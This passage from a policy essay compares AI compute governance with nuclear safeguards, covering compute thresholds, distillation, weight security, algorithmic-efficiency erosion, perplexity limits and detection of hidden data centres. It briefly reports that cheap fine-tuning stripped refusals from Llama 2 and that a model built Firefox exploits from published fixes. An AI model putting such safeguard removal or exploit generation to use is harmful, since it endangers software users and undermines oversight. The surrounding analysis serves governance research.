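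A regime that counts training compute would therefore gain a few months from its threshold. It could require the first company that reaches a dangerous capability to test its model and restrict access, but someone else might soon publish a similar one. Inspectors should be able to notice that second training run too, since 4,000 chips running for two months are hard to overlook. They would have to act before publication, because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. Mistral let developers, security specialists and government authorities test Large 4 for about three weeks before it released the weights. A regulator could use such a period to decide whether to allow publication.

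### Fine-tuning and distillation

People who download a model can fine-tune it with little compute, and a few thousand examples can be enough to give it a specialised skill or remove its safeguards. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed nearly all the refusals from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model with one chip and less than $200. No lab can enforce a guardrail once the weights are public, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

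Even MIRI's strict draft treaty, which would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, would allow someone to train Large 4 on another 340 billion tokens before reaching that limit.

Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which passes on some of the skill without the long training that produced it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to prepare about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller models on them. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a demanding American school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning directly on a model of that size, it solved 47 percent.

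If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10⁹, or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is 22 chip-days on H100s, compared with 290,000 at the EU threshold. The total for the small model should also include its original training, but any developer can start from a model that someone else has trained and published.

Distillation is also hard to see from outside. A developer can buy the answers it trains on from another company's service, whose chips run only ordinary inference. The AI Act counts compute used to generate training data, but a buyer may not know how much the seller used. Ansari notes a lack of independent checks on reported compute, and on the distillation and fine-tuning that developers might use to get around a threshold.

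Mistral reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, from 28 to 41 percent. The gain may be smaller, because Amazon measured Large 4 at only 30 percent on the same test.

Someone still has to train a strong model before others can distill it. Distillation mostly spreads existing skills, so a limit on the largest training runs would still slow the appearance of new ones, but it would do much less to limit who eventually gets them.

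### Why bomb designs did not spread bombs

Nuclear weapons also depend on information that is easy to copy. In the mid-1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they produced a credible plutonium design. Libya later bought a warhead design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it gave up its weapons programme in 2003 without having produced any material for a bomb.

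Nuclear safeguards can work even when weapon designs leak, because a design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Someone who has a model's weights needs chips to run it, but chips are much easier to get. Many companies rent them by the hour, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. AI Frontiers adds that companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available, while nobody has such a reason to spread plutonium.

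For some dangers, a model provides only a design. Someone who gets help with a pathogen also needs a laboratory, biological materials and practical skill, and governments can control some of these. Breaking into computers needs no rare material. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions, at about $1,000 each. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for a rented H100, $1,000 buys 400 chip-hours, or about 17 chip-days, and no inspectorate could follow every job of that size.

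### Large-scale use still takes many chips

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the main counterargument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If most further progress comes from using more compute for inference, Ord argues, open or stolen weights become less valuable, because whoever has them must still pay for the computation behind each answer. The first models to match human experts would also have less impact, since few people could afford to run many copies at once.

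Since heavy inference is also a way around training thresholds, Ord's argument supports counting chips more than it supports counting training compute.

Ord adds that the outcome depends on where the inference happens. A company can use it internally, by having a model reason at great length and then training the next model to reach the same answers quickly. The new weights again need little compute to run, and Ord considers the effects on governance much less clear. Distillation and reinforcement learning already work partly in this way, so the benefit of compute-heavy inference may not last long for any particular skill.

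Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on compute governance, emphasises how many users a country can serve. In a 2025 commentary for the research institute RAND, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere*, he argued that Chinese models could come close to American ones in tests while American companies kept a lead in total compute. That lead could let American companies serve more customers and run more AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own).

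Moonshot's experience supports Heim. The company had one of the best open models in the world, K3, but not enough chips to meet demand for it. In July 2026, eight days before it published K3's weights, it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because of the shortage. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported this in a headline beside 吕 (2026), *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*.

A rough calculation shows how many chips a popular service might need. Suppose a company serves open models to customers and processes 40 trillion tokens a day, most of them repeated text for which it can reuse earlier calculations. If one token in ten needed fresh computation, on a model with as many active weights as Large 4, the total would be 4 × 10²³ FLOP a day. That would take about 12,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, or several times as many at the lower speeds typical of generating text.

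Amazon's figures give another way to estimate the chips needed. Ergo's programming tasks cost $1.41 each on average. If all of that were spent on chips at $2.50 an hour, a million tasks a day would occupy about 23,500 chips, and a thousand tasks a day would need 24.

Inference is a substantial share of what companies spend on compute, but OpenAI appears to have spent more on research in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, including roughly $2 billion on serving users. Most of the rest went to research and experiments, and only a minority to the final training of released models. The estimate is two years old, and some of the research spending was on inference, for example to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

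Falling inference prices weaken the case for relying on chip counts. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of matching a given test score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. If the number of chips needed also fell 9-fold, the million tasks a day would need about 2,600 chips a year later. Part of the price drop comes from faster chips and smaller profit margins, so the number of chips may fall more slowly. Users may also spend the savings on more tasks or longer reasoning, which would keep total chip use high but would not make any one dangerous task expensive again.

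### Which dangers stay tied to large chip stocks

Training a new frontier model still takes thousands of chips for weeks. So does running enough AI agents to replace a large research staff or attack thousands of networks at once. An inspectorate that knows where the big clusters are could at least ask what they are used for, though, as already described, it would have trouble telling one use from another.

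Mass surveillance needs relatively few chips because a model reads text more efficiently than it writes it. Suppose 100 million people each send or receive 5,000 tokens a day. Reading all of it with Large 4 would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP a day, which 1,400 H100s could supply at 40 percent of peak speed. A smaller model would need far fewer chips. A safeguards regime that monitored only sites with tens of thousands of chips would miss this surveillance.

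A single software attack, advice on a weapon and the removal of a model's safeguards each take too little compute for a count of chips to help. To guard against them, a regime has to keep dangerous weights from spreading.

### Guarding the weights

States are responsible for guarding their own nuclear material against theft, and the IAEA can later find from its accounts that some is missing. An inventory cannot reveal the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so security has to stop the copying or catch it while it happens.

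*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, identifies 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware before delivery. It defines five security levels, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Its recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access, and encrypting the weights even while the model is running.

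A limit on outgoing data could also help, because a model's weights are much larger than the text it produces. At about four bytes a token, a site that generates 10 billion tokens a day sends out 40 gigabytes of text. If the connection were capped at that rate, copying K3's 5.56 terabytes would take 139 days, even if the site stopped serving customers. Inspectors could check the limit with the same network taps they might use to verify workloads. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a hard drive, or a customer from distilling the model through its answers.

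Security also doesn't stop developers from publishing weights on purpose. Controlling dangerous capabilities would require a rule about publication, with a test beforehand to decide which models it covers. Such a rule would have drawbacks. Amazon says its customers want open weights to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's skills can help defenders too. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban alone would have left Z.ai and Moonshot free to publish, so a rule on publication would need China's agreement as much as a limit on training would.

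## Keeping the threshold meaningful as algorithms improve

The European Union's threshold has been 10²⁵ FLOP since 2024, but each year developers find ways to train an equally good model with less computation. A capability that once required training above the threshold may later be achievable below it. The IAEA has not had this problem with plutonium, whose significant quantity (SQ) has been 8 kilograms since the 1970s, because the energy a plutonium atom releases in fission does not change.

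### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability with current methods. Efficiency doubles when a new method reaches the same test score with half the compute. Gains come from better network designs, better training recipes and, in most estimates, better data. They are hard to measure because leading developers usually change all of these at once and make the model bigger too.

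Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known formula for a model's error in predicting text:

error = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. To allow for better algorithms, they treated newer models as if they had more weights and more data than they did, by a factor that grew each year. In the best-fitting version, the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The estimate excludes improvements that developers make after pre-training.

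A later estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), covers more than text prediction. It uses a single capability scale for 179 models, built from 1,324 scores on 38 tests. Each generation of Meta's Llama models comes in several sizes with the same training recipe, so comparing the sizes shows how much capability compute adds by itself. Multiplying compute by *e*, or about 2.7, added 0.168 points. The leading models gained another 0.297 points a year that their compute did not explain, so better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying compute by *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6, each year. This figure is very uncertain. One Llama generation implies a factor of 4 a year and another implies 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

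The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The estimate Tadepalli considers most relevant is for running models, not training them, so the pooled figure is only a rough guide for a training threshold.

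### Bigger runs gain more

The trend that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found implies that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the period. Most saved less than half the compute, and all of them together made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

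They then trained models of several sizes and found that the biggest improvement, the switch from an older type of network called the LSTM to the transformer, saved more as compute increased. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total reduction was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

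Each algorithmic improvement shrinks the training run to which the next one applies. If better algorithms cut a run from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, a later invention that helps mainly large runs will save a smaller percentage of compute than it would have saved on the original run. A regulator who assumes the same percentage saving every year would then overestimate how fast the threshold weakens.

The evidence is limited because the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for these comparisons had 29 million weights, while Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion, and because they did not study inventions after 2023. They also show that the measured rate depends on the starting point. A series of increasingly large modern models improves by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage and no yearly improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer.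 The relevant starting point for the European threshold is the methods of 2023, whereas estimates that go back to 2012 include the one-off gain from inventing the transformer.

### Cheaper answers are a different trend

The price of using AI has fallen faster than any of these central estimates for training. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold on two mathematics tests.

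These are prices for running a model, and they can fall while the cost of training rises. A developer can train a smaller model on much more text until it matches a larger one, which makes each answer cheaper but can make training more expensive.

Tadepalli's estimate for running models, which removes the effect of better hardware, is about 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's price trend is 13-fold a year, which would leave a factor of about four for hardware, competition and everything else, although the two estimates come from different data. A regulator who used the price trend to predict training compute would expect the compute needed to match a 10²⁵ FLOP run to fall to about ten chip-days in four years. Almost none of the training estimates supports such a rapid fall.

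### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

If the compute needed for a capability falls *r*-fold each year, one that once took C operations will take C/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. The table starts from 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes about 290,000 H100 chip-days. The first two values of *r* are the central figures from Gundlach and colleagues and from Tadepalli. The value of 3 is close to the 2024 estimate, 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and 10 is a fast case.

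| Yearly fall in compute | After 1 year (FLOP) | After 2 years | After 4 years | On 100 H100s after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²³ | 149 days |
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²³ | 74 days |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 36 days |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 2 days |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 7 hours |

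At $2.50 an hour for a rented H100, the original run costs about $17 million. If compute needs fall 3-fold a year, matching its performance four years later would cost about $210,000, which a university department could afford. If they fall 10-fold a year, it would cost about $1,700, which is within a student's budget.

The site also gets smaller. Ten thousand H100s need a data centre, but a hundred draw about 100 kilowatts and fit into 13 ordinary servers. Even the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored can perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year, one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would come within reach of that cluster in about three and a half years. With a 10-fold yearly fall, it would take less than two.

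The rate at which algorithms improve may also change. Tadepalli modeled what happens when AI systems do more of the research on better AI. Research at the leading companies, measured by staff, has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Each doubling of cumulative research has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the doubling needed to sustain the next round. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, progress kept accelerating even though the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this share as a probability. But if such an acceleration happened, an inspectorate that only counted chips would not detect it, because the number of chips would not have changed.

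### Centrifuges shrank the plant but not the bomb

Nuclear inspectors have already seen one large gain in efficiency. The first big enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and takes about 2,400 kilowatt-hours for each separative work unit. Modern centrifuges take about 50. Making enough uranium enriched to 90 percent for one SQ takes about 5,400 of these units. To make that much in a year, a diffusion plant would draw an average of 1.5 megawatts for the separation, and a centrifuge plant about 31 kilowatts. In practice, diffusion plants were far larger because the process needs many stages.

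The smaller plants are harder to find and easier to build. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2014 that many countries, including developing ones, could make simple centrifuges without foreign help, so export controls would not stop a determined government. Chip smuggling and Huawei's factories raise a similar doubt about export controls on AI chips.

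However, better centrifuges cannot reduce the natural uranium needed for a bomb below a fixed minimum. If the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, any machine needs about 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium to make one SQ at 90 percent enrichment. A perfect machine that left none would still need 3.5 tonnes, because all the uranium-235 comes from the natural uranium. Inspectors who lose track of the centrifuges can therefore still look for missing uranium.

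Better bomb designs can somewhat reduce the amount of fissile material a weapon needs. But after half a century of argument, critics of the plutonium SQ would only halve it, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability halves in about eight months, according to the 2024 estimate. There must be some minimum for AI too, since a model has to process the data it learns from, but nobody knows how far current methods are above it.

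### Lowering the threshold

A regulator could divide the threshold by *r* every year so that it tracks the same capability. If *r* is 3, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP after four years. That is enough to train a model with 7 billion weights on about 3 trillion tokens, and a good home computer can run a model of that size. The rule would then apply to universities, small companies and some hobbyists.

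A lowered threshold would also cover people who use old methods. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 in 2023 on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who repeated that run would exceed the lowered threshold by a factor of seven and produce a model that nobody considers dangerous. A compute threshold has to be based on the best available algorithms, so it becomes stricter for everyone who doesn't have them.

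Inspectors would find the lower threshold of 1.2 × 10²³ much harder to check. At the illustrative site with 100,000 H100s, the smallest hidden run they could reliably detect in a 90-day balance is about five times the European threshold, but more than 400 times the lower one. Shavit's sampling scheme would require about 31 million inspections a year, up from roughly 380,000, which would take 31,000 inspectors.

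Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and this growth creates pressure to raise the threshold. A threshold meant to cover only the leading companies should rise with the largest runs, while one meant to prevent a particular danger should fall as algorithms improve. If the largest runs grow 5-fold a year and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 3-fold, the ratio between the two thresholds grows 15-fold every year.

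Ansari notes that the EU AI Act provides for updates to its threshold but contains no formula for them. The MIRI draft also allows changes, but it leaves little room for error. Scher and colleagues use estimates that put DeepSeek-R1's training at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only four times the draft's limit of 10²⁴. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3-fold each year, a developer could match R1 within the limit about 15 months after its January 2025 release. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at the limit will become more capable, potentially much more.

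### Using the threshold to buy time

A threshold that weakens can still delay the spread of a capability. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic and hardware progress among the limits of compute governance, and treat control over compute as a way to gain time, not as a permanent barrier. If a developer has 100 times too little compute for some capability and cannot get more chips, the wait is:

years of delay = log(100) ÷ log(*r*)

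This gives 6.2 years at 2.1-fold a year, 4.2 years at 3-fold and 2 years at 10-fold. The calculation assumes that nobody gives the developer a finished model, which companies do when they publish their models' weights.

Efficiency also helps the developers with the most compute. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in a 2023 paper that better algorithms let more people reach an existing capability and let the biggest spenders reach new ones. If everyone's compute goes three times as far, the leader is still ahead. Governments that watch the largest companies would therefore see a dangerous capability there first, and could prepare before others obtained it.

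The lead could even grow if Gundlach and colleagues are right that large runs gain more from better algorithms, since this favours developers who can afford such runs. The leaders are also still buying chips rapidly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that small developers catch up through improvements the whole field shares, and would catch up more slowly if companies kept their best methods secret. A regulator who wants more delay might therefore prefer secrecy, although it would make it harder to know how far a threshold has eroded.

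Extra years are useful only if somebody can use them to prepare. Software companies can find and fix flaws before attackers get a model that exploits them. Protection against a new pathogen may take longer than two years to develop, or may never be complete.

### Would limits on compute slow the algorithms too?

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress itself. An invention that helps mainly at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without large clusters could miss it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two ways to model this. In the usual one, capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute. In an extreme alternative, it works like this:

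capability = the smaller of (algorithms, compute) × compute

Suppose algorithms and compute both start at 10, so capability is 100 in either model. If algorithms improve to 20 and a treaty keeps compute at 10, capability rises to 200 in the usual model but stays at 100 in the alternative. Under the alternative model, a cap on training compute would continue to limit capability without any restriction on research.

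The same paper offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because compute was growing and they wanted to improve large runs. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs. Nobody has tested this, because compute for leading models grew throughout the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. A cap also might not stop big discoveries, since Sastry and colleagues note that the transformer's inventors used about as much compute as was already available.

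In addition to capping compute, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances frontier AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. This fits the arithmetic above, since a fixed limit on compute can last for decades only if *r* is also limited.

Nuclear policy offers a partial precedent for restricting publication. Governments keep weapon designs secret, and in 2001 the United States and Australia classified Silex, a laser enrichment process developed by a private Australian company. But governments have left most of the underlying laser physics open and intervened only when a process came close to practical enrichment. The equivalent for AI might be to leave general mathematics and computer science unrestricted but forbid publication of a method that halves the cost of training.

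A ban on research into better algorithms would be harder to enforce than nuclear secrecy. A physicist with a better bomb design has few lawful customers, while nearly every company that trains a model would pay for a better algorithm. The research needs no rare material, and anyone can test at least some ideas on a few chips. A ban could probably stop large companies from running organised research programmes, because any of their many employees might reveal the work, but it would be less effective against a small group that kept its results private.

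### Setting limits on capability instead

Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, so a regulator could try to measure the model directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist recommended using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pre-training, before reinforcement learning.

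Pachocki published OpenAI's own results, even though they reveal to competitors where the company stands. He suggested that companies adopt common limits and that each company not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and relax them as safety methods improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

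An advantage of perplexity over compute is that a limit based on it doesn't erode in the way the table shows. If a developer finds an algorithm that trains the same model with a third of the FLOP, the compute count falls but the perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a commenter who prefers it to compute alone for this reason.

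Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

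A limit on pre-training loss has a serious gap because it omits reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a 10-fold increase in pre-training compute. A company could make a similar gain while keeping its pre-training loss at the limit. The European compute threshold at least includes the operations spent on reinforcement learning.

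A perplexity limit would also be easier to game than an ordinary test. Companies normally want a high score, and cheating means learning the answers in advance. Under a limit they would want a poor score, which they could get by training the model to predict the test text badly. Perplexity also depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so companies would need a common test set and a common way to calculate the result. An inspectorate could choose secret text and run the test itself, but it would need access to the version of the model that exists straight after pre-training, which companies do not usually release.

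A broader capability scale would include what models learn later. The scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and a law could in principle set a limit on it. But a single number hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would care much more about the programming result than the average.

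Such a scale might be more useful for deciding when to revise a compute threshold. In simulations, Ho, Denain and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, their method still detected one 38 percent of the time, so a regulator should investigate an apparent acceleration before changing the threshold.

Inspectors can use perplexity or any other capability test only on models they know exist, and to discover a model they would still have to find the chips.

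## Looking for undeclared plants, data centres and scattered chips

The accounts at every declared site can balance while a country builds a bomb somewhere else. If the country mines its own uranium and enriches it in a secret plant, that uranium never enters the accounts, so checking them won't reveal it. The IAEA therefore distinguishes the correctness of a country's declarations (what it declared is true) from their completeness (it declared everything). A chip registry has the same weakness, because every entry could be accurate while unlisted chips are used to train a model elsewhere.

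### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel there, some of it highly enriched uranium, and found it all in place. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on a secret weapons programme, which the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) describes as extensive and located partly near the safeguarded research. The programme's main enrichment method used large magnets to bend beams of uranium ions so that lighter and heavier atoms landed in different places. The United States had used this method in the 1940s and then dropped it, and few people expected anyone to revive it.

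The inspectors had no routine right to enter the other buildings, because the standard agreement confined ordinary inspections to agreed points in declared plants. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for a secret site. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, notes that the longer the power went unused, the more governments saw it as reserved for very exceptional cases. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1997), some governments thought the agency should only verify declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions". They were also sensitive about the agency using other countries' intelligence.

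Satellites and spies had also missed most of the programme. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the US Air Force's survey of the war. Inspectors later found more than 20. The first proof that Iraq had enriched uranium came from microscopic particles on the clothing of hostages it had held. Then an Iraqi defector described the magnets, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while guards fired into the air.

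### North Korea in 1992

In its initial report to the IAEA in 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its reprocessing plant and dated them by radioactive decay.

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, as it did at Tokai. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago someone separated the plutonium:

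americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

Here *t* is the number of years since separation, and 14.3 years is the half-life of plutonium-241. For every 100 atoms of plutonium-241, there are about 5 americium atoms after one year, 10 after two years, and 16 after three. The North Korean samples had at least three different ages, so the plant had separated plutonium more times than the country had declared. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

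The samples proved that the history was false, but they could not show whether it left out a few grams of plutonium or enough for a bomb. To find out, the agency asked in February 1993 for a special inspection of two sites that looked like waste stores in American satellite pictures. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

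### What the Additional Protocol added

From 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed that safeguards must check whether countries' declarations are complete as well as correct. Inspectors were also checking South Africa's declaration at the time, and one of them told PNNL, an American government laboratory, that all three countries played an important part in strengthening the system.

The IAEA divided the reforms into two parts. Existing agreements already allowed some of them, including environmental sampling, satellite pictures and earlier information about the design of new plants. Others needed new legal authority, which countries give by adopting an additional protocol. The IAEA's board approved the model text for these protocols in May 1997.

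A country with an additional protocol declares every part of its nuclear industry, from mines to waste, along with related research and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. Inside, they can take the same kind of surface samples as in a declared enrichment plant. At Tuwaitha, the protocol would have let them into the buildings next to the reactors.

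*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure of safeguards where an additional protocol applied. The older system repeatedly missed undeclared plants, although other governments discovered them, or the countries abandoned their efforts, before the programmes produced weapons. The newer record is encouraging, but only a few countries are known to have attempted a serious violation under any of the strongest nuclear verification systems, and nobody can count undetected violations.

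The protocol is also voluntary. Syria had none in 2007, when Israel bombed a building there that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, as Hiroshima for Peace records. Even with a protocol, inspectors need a specific question to resolve before they can search outside declared sites, and the host can cover whatever it considers secret.

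Environmental sampling works best close to the source. Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, report that field exercises in Europe could track a commercial plant's enrichment level from its particles, but that this might fail if a state tried to stop the particles escaping. The protocol allows wide-area sampling to look for unknown plants, but only after the board has approved the method.

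Material accountancy helps with the search by forcing a secret programme to start from natural uranium. If a country could divert reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent, its hidden plant would need only about a quarter of the enrichment work required to reach 90 percent from natural uranium, assuming its waste was as rich as natural uranium. The plant could then be correspondingly smaller and harder to find. Counting new chips at the factory has a similar benefit, because a hidden data centre that cannot get new chips has to use old ones.

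### The signs of a hidden data centre

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, describes large-scale compute as detectable because of its physical size, as do Sastry and colleagues. Nearly all the power a data centre draws becomes heat, which it has to get rid of. Investigators can therefore look for power lines, generators and cooling equipment, and Ansari adds that infrared cameras can sometimes detect the heat itself.

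These signs are weaker at smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of cooling equipment with the most computation each site could do in a year, assuming the speed an H100 achieves in practice.

| H100 equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Computation in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
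| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts. They cite a test in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The evidence is thin, as they acknowledge, because it comes from one study of sites that nobody was hiding. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to conceal a site could make detection harder.

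The 10-megawatt limit also corresponds to more computation with each generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, with 237 megawatts of power available for computing, and will have 904,000 with 395 megawatts in 2028. Ten megawatts at that site supports about 8,400 H100 equivalents now and would support about 23,000 in 2028.

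A large power supply does not prove that a site is used for AI. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which can draw as much as 500 megawatts. Some factories also run day and night. Even an accurate search would produce many false leads. If software screened a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have 1,000 sites to rule out.

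Purchases and people can help narrow the list. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown buyers. Knowing who owns the chips may not reveal where they are, but it gives investigators somebody to ask.

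Baker and colleagues also propose protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology and can reveal a site that analysts would not recognise in satellite images, as the Iraqi defector did. How well the methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

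Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that underwater sites are a comparatively unlikely way to hide large-scale training, and that the best chance of detecting them is during construction and maintenance.

### What public trackers have found

Published lists of data centres vary in quality, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as an independent check. Epoch AI combines such pictures with building permits and company documents. It looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and follows construction from land clearing to the finished roof. It estimates a site's power by measuring the chillers and cooling towers.

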